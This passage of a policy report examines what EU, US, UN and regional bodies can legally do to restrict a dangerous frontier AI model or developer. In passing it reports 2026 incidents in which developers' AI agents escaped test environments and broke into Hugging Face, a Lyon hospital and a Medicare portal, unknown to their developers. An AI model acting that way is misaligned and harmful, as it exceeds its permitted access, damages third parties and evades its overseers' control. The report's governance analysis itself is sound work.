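3. Evaluation. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may test the model itself or through outside experts, after consulting the AI Board, on which each member state has one representative. It must show either that the information it already has is insufficient or that there is a systemic risk to investigate.
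4. Measures. *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its ordinary duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For risk reduction, an evaluation must first have raised "serious and substantiated concern". For restriction, withdrawal or recall, the article requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate. A developer may offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding.
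5. Fines. Under *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission must find that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules, withheld information or access, or ignored a requested measure. It has to send the developer its preliminary findings first and hear the reply.
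6. Judicial review. The Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, and it may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Under the EU treaties a lawsuit does not suspend a decision automatically. The developer has to persuade the judges to suspend it.

No member state has a veto in this procedure. Governments are represented on the Board, but it only advises, so France could not block a measure against the French developer Mistral the way the United States could block a Security Council resolution.

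*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a set of procedural rules adopted in July 2026, makes the evaluation power more intrusive than the Act's wording suggests. Evaluators may ask for the model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. They may also have the developer switch off any logging of their activity. A company that keeps its strongest safety tests secret would struggle to withhold them from these evaluators.

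Those rules also provide the quickest way to ban a model. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks sound on first examination. Under the ordinary procedure, a developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. The Act's articles on models do not mention interim measures, so a developer could argue in court that the Commission gave itself a power the legislators had not granted. No court appears to have ruled on this.

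Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" that a developer remove a model, but it cannot remove the model from the company's servers itself. If the developer refuses, the penalty in the Act is a fine. A company that valued a model at more than 3% of its turnover could in principle keep selling it, though continued refusal would invite further penalties. Few large companies would openly defy the Commission in a market they wanted to stay in.

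### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Before 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only engage informally with developers, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is more likely to be right, because 29 August was a Saturday and his firm represents model developers.

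One set of requests concerned safety: how developers secure their models, whether outside experts test them, and how developers monitor them after release. The other concerned copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the safety requests went to about ten companies and the copyright and data requests to about twenty, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms.

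The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which raises a doubt about whether they were binding. Mondaq explains that under the rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request but risks a fine if it answers falsely. Under the stricter rules for models, Article 91 requires the developer to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. As those articles are written, the requests were binding despite their title.

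The Commission toughened its public statements after the summer's incidents. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and that the Commission could even recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls a public threat of recall over specific incidents new. In October Virkkunen said in Dublin that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules. The Office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

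On 6 November the AI Office asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is a serious weakness in a system that starts with questions to the developer, because a developer can answer truthfully and still be wrong about what its agents did.

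The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a restriction of a model or a fine.

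Five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the EU was still at the lowest level of corrective action. That pace is normal for regulators building a case that has to hold up in court, but it would be far too slow for a system that was still spreading. The Commission has not yet shown that it can use its interim measures within days.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

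The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Because the agents escaped during tests, some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply to them (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, October 2026).

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who reads the Act differently. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This reading fits poorly with the Act's definition of placing a model on the market, which is making it available for the first time, because a company whose agent breaks into somebody's servers has not made a product available to them.

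The Commission has better arguments. Recital 97 of the Act exempts purely internal use of a model only if that use does not affect people's rights, and a break-in may well affect them. The recital is not binding, but it guides interpretation. The exemption also ends once a model is on sale. If the escaped agents ran on a model that Europeans could already use, the developer had to assess and reduce its systemic risks, and could hardly avoid that duty by calling the incident a test. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar approach, which is to treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Much depends on which models escaped, which is one of the questions the AI Office asked in November. The developers have the stronger case if no one outside the company had ever used the model.

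### What a market ban cannot stop

If the Commission got an American developer to withdraw its best model from Europe, Europeans would lose access, but the developer could still train the successor in Texas, and its engineers could still use the withdrawn model inside the company. The EU cannot order either activity to stop. It can only make continued access to European customers depend on how the company behaves. A developer that has never offered a model in Europe probably has no obligations to the Commission under these rules.

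Its fines face a similar limit. The Commission calculates them from worldwide turnover, but it can collect them only where the company has assets within reach of European courts, and American courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign penalties. This matters mainly for companies that have neither subsidiaries nor contracts in Europe.

Corrective action is harder still when a model's weights are public. An open licence does not exempt a developer from the duties that come with systemic risk, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission can therefore order the developer to take down its download page, and national authorities can act against businesses that build the model into products sold in Europe. Neither can erase the copies on private computers, so the power to keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding is more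 useful here than the power to recall it.

National regulators can also use other laws. Italy acted against DeepSeek under data protection law, and police can investigate an AI agent's break-in at a hospital in Lyon as they would any other break-in. After sexually explicit manipulated images appeared on X, the Commission opened an investigation into the company in January 2026 over its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security. It did so under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. Under any of these laws, investigators who want evidence or machines in another country have to ask its authorities for help.

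### What the host state can order

The government of the developer's own country faces none of these territorial obstacles. It can search the offices, seize the computers and stop the training run if its constitution and laws allow it. US legislators, however, have been more willing to require officials to collect information than to give them powers to stop anything.

California's main AI law is Senate Bill 53 of 2025. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and bases its duties on "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can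 seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require a licence or give any agency the power to halt training.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely and letting the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is mainly another disclosure law, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

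In its National Policy Framework, the US administration favors future federal legislation over separate state laws of this kind and relies on existing regulators, according to Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*. Oweke thinks Congress is too divided to pass such legislation soon. In the meantime, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices, and prosecutors can charge people with hacking. But the federal hacking law generally requires that someone acted intentionally or knowingly, which is hard to prove when an AI agent did something its developer never asked for.

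Stopping a training run in California would therefore probably take a court order, a creative use of emergency powers or a new statute. Kratsios told the Security Council that Americans' own representatives would legislate, but no such law existed when he spoke. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that several American states were investigating the incidents by November 2026. An investigation can produce the evidence for an injunction even without a dedicated AI law.

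China's 2023 rules on generative AI have limits similar to those of the European rules. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exclude research and development that the public cannot use. Chinese authorities can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. The Chinese state also has far wider informal control over its companies and could halt a training run without citing these rules, but foreign governments have no right to make it do so.

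### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor a market the size of the EU's. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence as markets, rule-makers or participants in international negotiations. They call these AI middle powers and include the EU because Mistral's models fall below their computing threshold for the frontier. They checked laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills, provision by provision, for duties to assess systemic risk, ways to evaluate and verify models, prohibitions with some means of detecting breaches, and incident reporting.

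Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction imposed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the evaluation bodies had no power to act on their findings. A government whose evaluators lacked this power could learn that a model was dangerous and then have to look for a privacy or consumer law that applied.

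The study also found that prohibitions concerned what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Rules on use apply when somebody misuses a model, but they help little against a model whose capabilities are themselves dangerous or an agent that attacks without being instructed to.

The paper is a working draft, and counting provisions gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as a power to ban. The finding about developers' duties does not depend on that weighting, because it concerns an absence. Schwab and colleagues conclude that governments can close many of these gaps at home before the world agrees on which capabilities to prohibit. That seems right for powers over the local market, since Australia would not need a treaty to pass a law letting its regulators demand test results and suspend a model's sale.

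Anton Leicht, whose work the study discusses, is more sceptical. He argues that middle powers have little chance of constraining frontier development through domestic law and should concentrate on how AI is deployed. He has a point about most of the twenty, which have too little market power to change how an American company trains a model. The disagreement depends on whether the EU has enough.

### Does Europe end up legislating for everyone?

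If a developer changes its model to satisfy the Commission and sells the same model everywhere, people in Nairobi and Ohio live with rules made by legislators they did not elect. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels Effect in 2012. It happens when making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making a separate version for Europe.

Schwab and colleagues report a dispute over whether AI is such a product. One view is that developers can comply cheaply by keeping the trained model the same and giving only European customers the fuller risk assessments and documents. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, apply to the model itself, so customising them for each market would cost too much. Both views can be right about different duties. A developer can prepare documents for Europe alone,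 but it has only one set of model weights, so any better protection against theft applies in every market.

The usual answer to the charge that the EU legislates for other countries is that no developer has to sell in Europe. This answer has some merit, because a condition of entry is milder than an order carried out on another state's territory, and developers do sometimes stay away. In 2024 Meta withheld new image-reading versions of its Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Developers can also leave temporarily, as OpenAI did when Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in 2023. It blocked Italian users, changed its privacy practices and returned about a month later.

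But the fact that a developer can leave the EU market does not give people in Nairobi a say. This objection is weakest when the EU demands evidence of safety, because a test result harms no one elsewhere. It is stronger when the EU demands a change that makes the model less useful to people who face different risks. The Commission could partly address this by hearing from foreign users before it imposes such a change. The Act guarantees the developer a hearing, but its main procedures for models give foreign users no comparable right.

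The Commission also loses much of its influence over a developer's next model once the developer leaves the European market, because the developer has no European sales left to lose. The Commission can still fine the company for past conduct within five years. The threat of a ban is therefore a more effective way to influence a foreign laboratory than the ban itself. Washington can make it harder for the EU to issue that threat. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension.

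## Can the UN General Assembly act when the Security Council is blocked?

When the Security Council is blocked, the UN General Assembly can meet within a day and recommend sanctions, inspections or a halt to a training run. It has 193 member countries, and none of them has a veto. Governments do not have to follow its recommendations, because the Assembly can make binding decisions only on a few matters, such as the UN budget.

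### The Uniting for Peace procedure

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Security Council could approve a military response only because the Soviet delegation was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet delegates returned in August, and the United States wanted a way around their veto. On 3 November, the Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. The resolution set out a four-step procedure for the Assembly to act when a veto blocks the Council.

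1. Trigger. The Council has failed to act because its permanent members disagree, and there appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Most lawyers think a veto or the threat of one is enough, according to the Assembly for Peace Handbook's *Uniting for Peace* (2024), part of a United Nations University guide to the Assembly's practice. Some insist on an actual veto.
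2. Calling the session. If the Assembly is not already sitting, nine members of the Council can call an emergency special session. This is a procedural vote, so no permanent member can block it. A majority of UN members, currently 97, can also call one. The Assembly may then meet within 24 hours.
3. Voting. Under Article 18 of the UN Charter, a recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. Abstentions do not count, so a resolution can pass with the support of less than half the membership.
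4. Result. The Assembly recommends collective measures to UN members, and each government decides whether to take them.

The resolution gave the Assembly no powers it did not already have under the Charter. It mainly let the Assembly act faster, which mattered more when the Assembly met only from September to December.

The trigger for an emergency session is hard to meet for AI, because nobody appears to have tabled a Council draft on frontier developers that could be vetoed. Washington's general refusal of global control might count as a threat to veto, but that would be a strained reading. A government that wanted an emergency session would do better to put a draft to the Council first and let it fail. It could also raise AI at an ordinary session of the Assembly, where no state can veto recommendations. Article 12 of the Charter bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute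 or situation that the Council is dealing with, but in practice the two bodies often work on the same crisis.

### Where recommending ends and enforcing begins

The International Court of Justice's *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962) gives the clearest account of the Assembly's powers. The case arose after France and the Soviet Union refused to pay for peacekeeping in the Congo, and the Soviet Union also refused to pay for the force in Egypt. Opponents of the charges argued that only the Security Council could decide on action for peace and security. The Court rejected that argument by nine votes to five.

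The Court started from Article 24 of the Charter, which gives the Council "primary" responsibility for peace. It reasoned that "primary" does not mean exclusive, so the Assembly has a role too. Article 11 requires the Assembly to refer to the Council any question on which "action" is necessary, but the Court read "action" as coercive or enforcement action, which only the Council can order. On this reading, the Assembly may recommend measures in a particular crisis, organise peacekeeping with the consent of the states concerned, and set up bodies to investigate, observe and supervise. How those bodies operate also depends on those states' consent.

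The General Assembly could ask the United States to halt a training run and could offer to send inspectors, but the inspectors could not enter a data centre in Texas unless the US government agreed.

The Assembly's budget decisions do bind members, so it could fund an AI investigation from compulsory contributions, including America's, though it might have trouble collecting them. France and the Soviet Union still refused to pay after the Court's opinion. Under the Charter, a member two years behind on its contributions loses its vote, but in 1964 the Assembly avoided almost all formal voting for a session so that it would not have to apply this rule to them.

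### Suez and Ukraine

Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October 1956 under a plan agreed with Britain and France, whose troops landed a few days later. Britain and France vetoed two Council drafts calling on Israel to withdraw. The Council then referred the matter to the Assembly by 7 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Britain and France voted against the referral but could not block it. On 2 November the Assembly called for a ceasefire and withdrawal by 64 votes to 5, with 6 abstentions. Three days later it approved the first armed UN peacekeeping force by 57 votes to none, with 19 abstentions. British and French troops had left by 22 December, according to UN Peacekeeping.

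American financial pressure reinforced the General Assembly's votes. Britain was running short of dollars, and the United States refused to support the pound until the British withdrew. The peacekeepers depended on consent. Egypt let them in and Israel did not, so they patrolled only the Egyptian side of the border, and they left in 1967 when Egypt told them to.

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and vetoed a Security Council draft ordering it to stop. The Council then voted 11 to 1, with 3 abstentions, to refer the matter to the Assembly. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore the aggression and demand an immediate withdrawal. Russia ignored the demand. The Assembly for Peace Handbook's *11th Emergency Special Session* (2024) lists nine further resolutions. One suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council, which the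 Assembly has the power to do. Another recommended a register of war damage, which the Council of Europe then created.

Support for resolutions on Ukraine later fell. In February 2025 a European-backed text passed by 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions, and the United States voted against it. A year later a resolution demanding a ceasefire passed by 107 to 12, with 51 abstentions. The texts differed, so the votes are not strictly comparable, but they suggest how much an Assembly majority depends on what the United States does.

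The Assembly succeeded over Suez when it had the support of the United States, which had leverage over the invaders. A case against an American AI developer would be more like Ukraine, because the Assembly would be acting against a permanent member. If a reckless developer were based in a small country and the great powers wanted it stopped, Suez would be the better comparison.

### A debate after every veto

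In April 2022 the Assembly adopted, without a vote, a rule that it will debate every veto unless an emergency session is already dealing with the matter. The debate needs no majority vote, and the subject need not be a threat to the peace. The UN General Assembly's *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022) puts the vetoing state first on the speakers' list and invites the Council to submit a special report beforehand. The United States, Britain and France co-sponsored the rule.

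By the end of the Assembly's session in September 2026, permanent members had cast 20 vetoes since the rule began. Fourteen led to a debate and emergency sessions took up the other six, according to the Assembly for Peace Handbook's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, updated August 2026). None of the 14 debates produced a resolution. One followed Russia's veto of a draft on an arms race in outer space, which is probably the closest precedent for a draft on AI. If the United States vetoed a draft to protect a developer, the rule would require little more than a debate among the Assembly's member states.

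### Investigating without the Council

Governments have had more success getting around vetoes when they wanted to collect evidence. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have referred Syria to the International Criminal Court. On 21 December 2016 the General Assembly, without using Uniting for Peace, voted 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to create a body that collects evidence of serious crimes in Syria and prepares files for prosecutors. Russia protested that the Assembly had exceeded its powers. The body cannot prosecute anyone, and for its first eight years the Syrian government kept it out of the country. Its staff worked from refugees' testimony, smuggled documents and satellite images, and answered hundreds of requests for help from national investigators.

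A similar dispute arose over chemical weapons in Syria. In 2015 the Council set up a joint team to establish who was using them, but in late 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate three times. Britain then led a call for a special conference of the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 27 June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the convention, identify those responsible. In its first findings, published in April 2020, the organisation's new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017. A year later the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation.

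The chemical-weapons route depends on a treaty that Syria had joined, and no equivalent treaty covers frontier AI. The 2016 route is available now. An Assembly body could gather evidence about an escaped AI agent from its victims, with their governments' consent. Australia could hand over the logs of its Medicare statistics portal without US permission, and Hugging Face could supply its records. The investigators would still lack the model's weights and the developer's internal messages, which might be the only way to tell whether the company had ignored a warning.

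Both bodies were slow. The Syria mechanism did not have a head until July 2017, and the chemical-weapons team took almost two years to assign blame. Bodies this slow may be good enough for establishing responsibility after an incident, but they would not help a government stop an AI agent that is still spreading.

### Could the Assembly recommend a halt?

The General Assembly could act under Article 14 of the Charter, which lets it recommend measures for the peaceful adjustment of any situation likely to impair the general welfare or friendly relations among nations. It could pass a resolution asking a host state to suspend a training run, and asking everyone else to stop supplying the developer with chips or buying its services.

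The Assembly has recommended sanctions many times, and the Assembly for Peace Handbook's *Sanctions and Sanctioning Measures* (2024) collects the precedents. In 1951 the Assembly recommended an arms embargo against China and North Korea. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, the Assembly asked members to stop supplying Israel with arms. In 2024 it called for sanctions on "persons" who maintain Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory, so the sanctions it recommends need not target only governments.

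The Assembly's calls for action have had uneven results. It first called for sanctions on South Africa over apartheid in 1962, and the Council followed with a voluntary arms embargo in 1963 and a mandatory one in 1977. In 2021 the Assembly asked members to stop arms reaching Myanmar, but this had little impact, according to World Politics Review's *The U.N. General Assembly Eyes a Bigger Role in International Security*.

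The Assembly's record on coercive economic measures is also a political obstacle. Since 1980 it has opposed such measures more often than it has recommended them, and in 1991 it condemned their use by developed countries against developing ones. Many members would see a chip embargo as another such measure. A request to suspend one model until outside experts had tested it would probably attract more votes.

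Johnson (2014), in *Uniting for Peace*, points out that the 1950 resolution lets the General Assembly recommend force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, not in response to a mere threat. A dangerous training run is at most a threat, so the resolution gives the Assembly no basis for recommending a strike on a data centre.

### Would a recommendation excuse an unlawful act?

A government often would not need a legal excuse to act. For example, it may need none to bar a model from its own public services. It would need one if it broke a trade agreement, or if its technicians disabled servers in another country without permission.

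In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, listed six circumstances that excuse otherwise unlawful conduct: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. A recommendation by the Assembly is not among them. It also does not override other treaties, because Article 103 of the Charter gives priority to members' *obligations* under the Charter, and a recommendation creates none. For the same reason, a state that broke World Trade Organization rules on the Assembly's advice could not rely on the exception for Charter obligations and would have to invoke its own essential security interests.

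Some lawyers give General Assembly recommendations more weight. Hersch Lauterpacht, a judge at the International Court of Justice, wrote in 1955 that they could, on proper occasions, give members legal authority to act on them. A recommendation may therefore help a state a little, for example by supporting its claim that it acted in good faith and not to weaken a competitor. It probably does not cover breaking into someone else's data centre, because the Assembly has no power to order coercion and it is hard to see how it could authorise others to use it against a state that objects.

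### Could the UN's scientific panel certify the danger?

Before voting on any of this, most governments would want someone credible to confirm that the danger was real. The obvious candidate is Bengio's panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly created it without a vote on 26 August 2025, together with an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), they synthesise and analyse existing research in one annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, with thematic briefs as needed. The co-chairs may also update the Assembly up to twice a year. The mandate excludes military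 AI.

The panel could report that published studies show a type of model to be dangerous. Certifying that a particular company's unreleased model is dangerous would be much harder, because the panel has no power to demand documents, test a model or inspect a laboratory. Unlike the EU's scientific panel, it has no procedure for issuing a formal alert about a single model. A recommendation to halt one would also be hard to reconcile with the word "non-prescriptive".

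The Global Dialogue is weaker still. Governments, companies and other groups meet for up to two days a year, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, and the co-chairs write a summary. After the 2027 meeting, its co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities. The Assembly may reconsider the mandates of the Dialogue and the panel in its 2027–28 session, when it could, without the Council's approval, give the panel a procedure for urgent warnings.

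The United States would resist action by the Assembly. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It lost by 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions, and was joined only by Paraguay, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

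### What a two-thirds vote is worth

The 117 votes show that many governments will defy the United States over AI when they have little to lose. Seventy-two members did not vote. A resolution asking members to stop using an American developer's services would burden them, especially those whose ministries run on American cloud computing, so some of the 117 would probably abstain.

Still, a vote in the Assembly would be better evidence of outside support than a small coalition's own assurance. The dozen poor countries that the ten wealthy democracies failed to consult in the earlier example could put their case there and vote, and an emergency session would take days rather than months. The vote would not prove that the world's people agreed, because Tuvalu's vote counts as much as India's and many of the governments voting do not answer to their own citizens. Even so, a lopsided defeat would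 be a good reason for the coalition to reconsider.

The Assembly's lack of binding power matters less when governments already have the legal authority to act at home and want international support for using it. The European Commission can restrict a model in Europe whatever the Assembly decides, but a supportive resolution would make it harder for the US government to portray the restriction as an attack on American business. When the only effective measure is to shut down a computer in a country whose government refuses to cooperate, a resolution passed by a two-thirds majority changes the legal position very little.

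## Can a regional organisation authorise intervention?

Unlike the General Assembly, some regional organisations can impose sanctions or send troops under treaties that bind their members. When officers tried to overthrow the government of Benin in December 2025, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) sent soldiers from four countries to protect it. Regional organisations have much weaker powers over states outside their region, and the UN Charter forbids them to use coercion without the Security Council's permission.

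### What Articles 52 and 53 allow

Article 52 of the United Nations Charter lets regional organisations deal with matters of peace and security that suit regional action. Their members should try to settle local disputes through these organisations before taking them to the Security Council. Under Article 53, the Council may use regional organisations for enforcement action, but they may not take such action without the Council's authorisation. Article 54 requires them to keep the Council fully informed, including about operations they are still planning.

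*Reading Article 53 Against the Practice It No Longer Describes* (Rawat and Sinha, 2026) traces the rule to the interwar regional security pacts, which answered to no central body and did nothing to prevent the Second World War. The Charter's drafters wanted the troops and local knowledge that regional organisations could offer, but also wanted an outside judgment before anyone used force.

The Charter does not define enforcement action, but the *Certain Expenses* opinion equated it with coercion. According to Rawat and Sinha, most scholars therefore do not count deployments that the territorial state consents to, or internal discipline such as suspending a member from an organisation's meetings. Article 53 would not apply if Ghana invited ECOWAS technicians to disconnect a data centre in Accra, but it probably would if ECOWAS sent soldiers in over Ghana's objections.

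NATO has avoided calling itself a regional organisation in this sense, partly to escape the duty to report to the Council. It presents itself as an alliance for collective self-defence, but that label does not exempt it from the Charter's general ban on force when nobody has attacked a member.

### Do economic sanctions need the Council's approval?

A regional organisation is far more likely to cut off a developer's chip supply than to use military force against it, so it matters whether an embargo counts as enforcement action. Article 41 includes embargoes among the Council's own coercive measures, which suggests that they do count. According to a similarly strict commentary from the Académie de Géopolitique de Paris, the Council must identify a threat to the peace before anyone imposes sanctions on a state.

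Governments have mostly behaved as if the strict view were wrong. In August 1960 the Organization of American States (OAS) imposed sanctions on the Dominican Republic, whose ruler had tried to have Venezuela's president killed. The Soviet Union asked the Security Council to approve the sanctions, which would have implied that they needed its approval, but the Council only took note of them. In *Countermeasures and Sanctions*, White cites OAS measures against Cuba in the 1960s and Haiti in the 1990s, and European measures against Yugoslavia, all taken without the Council's authority. To him, this practice suggests that Article 53 covers only military coercion.

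White is less confident about sanctions that aim to punish a state or change its government. A regional embargo that falls outside Article 53 may still break a trade agreement.

### Approval afterwards: Liberia, 1990

Charles Taylor's rebels invaded Liberia in December 1989, and by the following summer they were besieging the capital, Monrovia. The Security Council had not taken up the war. On 7 August 1990 a committee of five ECOWAS governments, including Nigeria's, created a force, ECOMOG, to bring about a ceasefire and restore order, and its troops landed later that month. Liberia's president, Samuel Doe, had asked for help, but he controlled little beyond part of the capital. Taylor rejected the force, and Burkina Faso protested that the committee had no right to send it.

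The Security Council praised ECOWAS in January 1991 and again in Resolution 788 of November 1992, which also imposed an arms embargo on Liberia. In 1997 the Council expressed support for ECOWAS over Sierra Leone, where the organisation had again intervened without the Council's prior authorisation. African governments concluded from these cases that the Council could approve an urgent regional intervention "after the fact", and said so in their joint position of 2005, the Ezulwini Consensus.

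Some lawyers treat the Council's praise over Liberia as retroactive authorisation, and others think ECOWAS needed none because Doe had invited it. Rawat and Sinha hold that Article 53 requires approval before the troops move, and that neither silence nor later funding can replace it. They are right about the text of the Charter, but the Council never censured ECOWAS, so other organisations could reasonably conclude that they might also escape censure if they intervened without prior approval.

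Asking for the Security Council's approval after an intervention also reverses the effect of the veto. One permanent member can block approval beforehand, but once the troops are in place, one permanent member that supports the intervention can block a demand that they leave.

The Liberian precedent would help against an AI system only if the Security Council had failed to act because it was slow or inattentive. No permanent member was determined to keep ECOWAS out of Liberia. A US government that would veto action against an American developer beforehand would not approve it afterwards.

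Approval afterwards also makes sense only for measures that governments can reverse. They can cut a data centre's network connection for a week and restore it if the Council objects, but they cannot undo an air strike or return a developer's model weights after erasing every copy. Governments that intend to seek approval later should have their measures lapse on a fixed date unless a wider body confirms them.

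### Consent given in advance: the African Union

African governments founded the African Union (AU) partly in reaction to the Rwandan genocide, during which its predecessor had kept to a policy of non-interference. Article 4(h) of the AU's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act of 2000, gives the AU the right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly of heads of state decides whether to intervene, by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The article does not require the Security Council's prior authorisation.

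The AU Assembly has never used this power. It came closest over Burundi, where political killings followed the president's decision to seek a third term in 2015. That December, the AU's Peace and Security Council, a committee of 15 member states, approved a force of up to 5,000 personnel and threatened to recommend intervention under Article 4(h) if the government refused to let the force in. Burundi's president said his people would fight it. In January 2016 the AU's heads of state decided to send a delegation instead, so the UN Security Council never had to say whether the AU needed its permission.

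The argument for Article 4(h) is that a state may invite foreign troops onto its territory, so it may also agree to them beforehand in a treaty. Lawyers disagree about whether that consent still holds if the government in office objects. Some think ratification is enough for as long as the state remains a member. Others reply that consent to force has to exist when the troops arrive, and that members' obligations under the UN Charter override any regional treaty. The second view is stronger where force is concerned, since otherwise any group of states could escape Article 53 by signing a treaty. Advance consent to milder measures is unproblematic, and states routinely accept inspections this way. A precommitment regime for AI would face the same dispute if it allowed force.

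Article 4(h) would rarely apply to an AI system, because it covers only atrocities. It would apply to a government that used AI to organise a massacre, but only because of the massacre. It would not apply to a government that let a dangerous training run continue.

Some regional treaties are broader. ECOWAS's 1999 security protocol lets a council of member governments respond to coups, massive human rights violations and any other situation it decides to include. The protocol could cover an AI system that was disabling power grids across West Africa, if a member state hosted the computers running it. But no leading frontier developer has its headquarters in the region.

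The United States belongs to the Rio Treaty of 1947, a defence pact among American states that is broad enough to cover AI. The treaty applies to any situation that might endanger the peace of the Americas. Its members can order a break in economic relations or communications by a two-thirds vote, and the decision binds all of them. In a dispute between American states, those directly involved do not vote. On paper, Latin American governments could therefore cut these links with the United States over a runaway AI system, and the United States could not veto the decision. They are very unlikely to do so, since most of them depend on trade with the United States, which has dominated the pact from the start.

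China has accepted nothing comparable. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, the main regional security body it belongs to, decides by consensus and is committed to non-interference.

### Moral necessity: Kosovo, 1999

By early 1999 Yugoslav and Serbian forces had driven hundreds of thousands of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo from their homes. The Security Council had demanded an end to the violence, but Russia and China opposed authorising force. NATO's 19 governments agreed to act anyway, and on 24 March they began a bombing campaign that lasted 78 days.

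Two days later Russia asked the Council to demand an end to the bombing, and lost the vote 12 to 3. In June, after Yugoslavia gave in, the Council authorised an international force for Kosovo but did not approve the bombing retroactively. Outside the Council, the reaction was more hostile. The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, declared that a right of humanitarian intervention had no basis in the Charter or international law.

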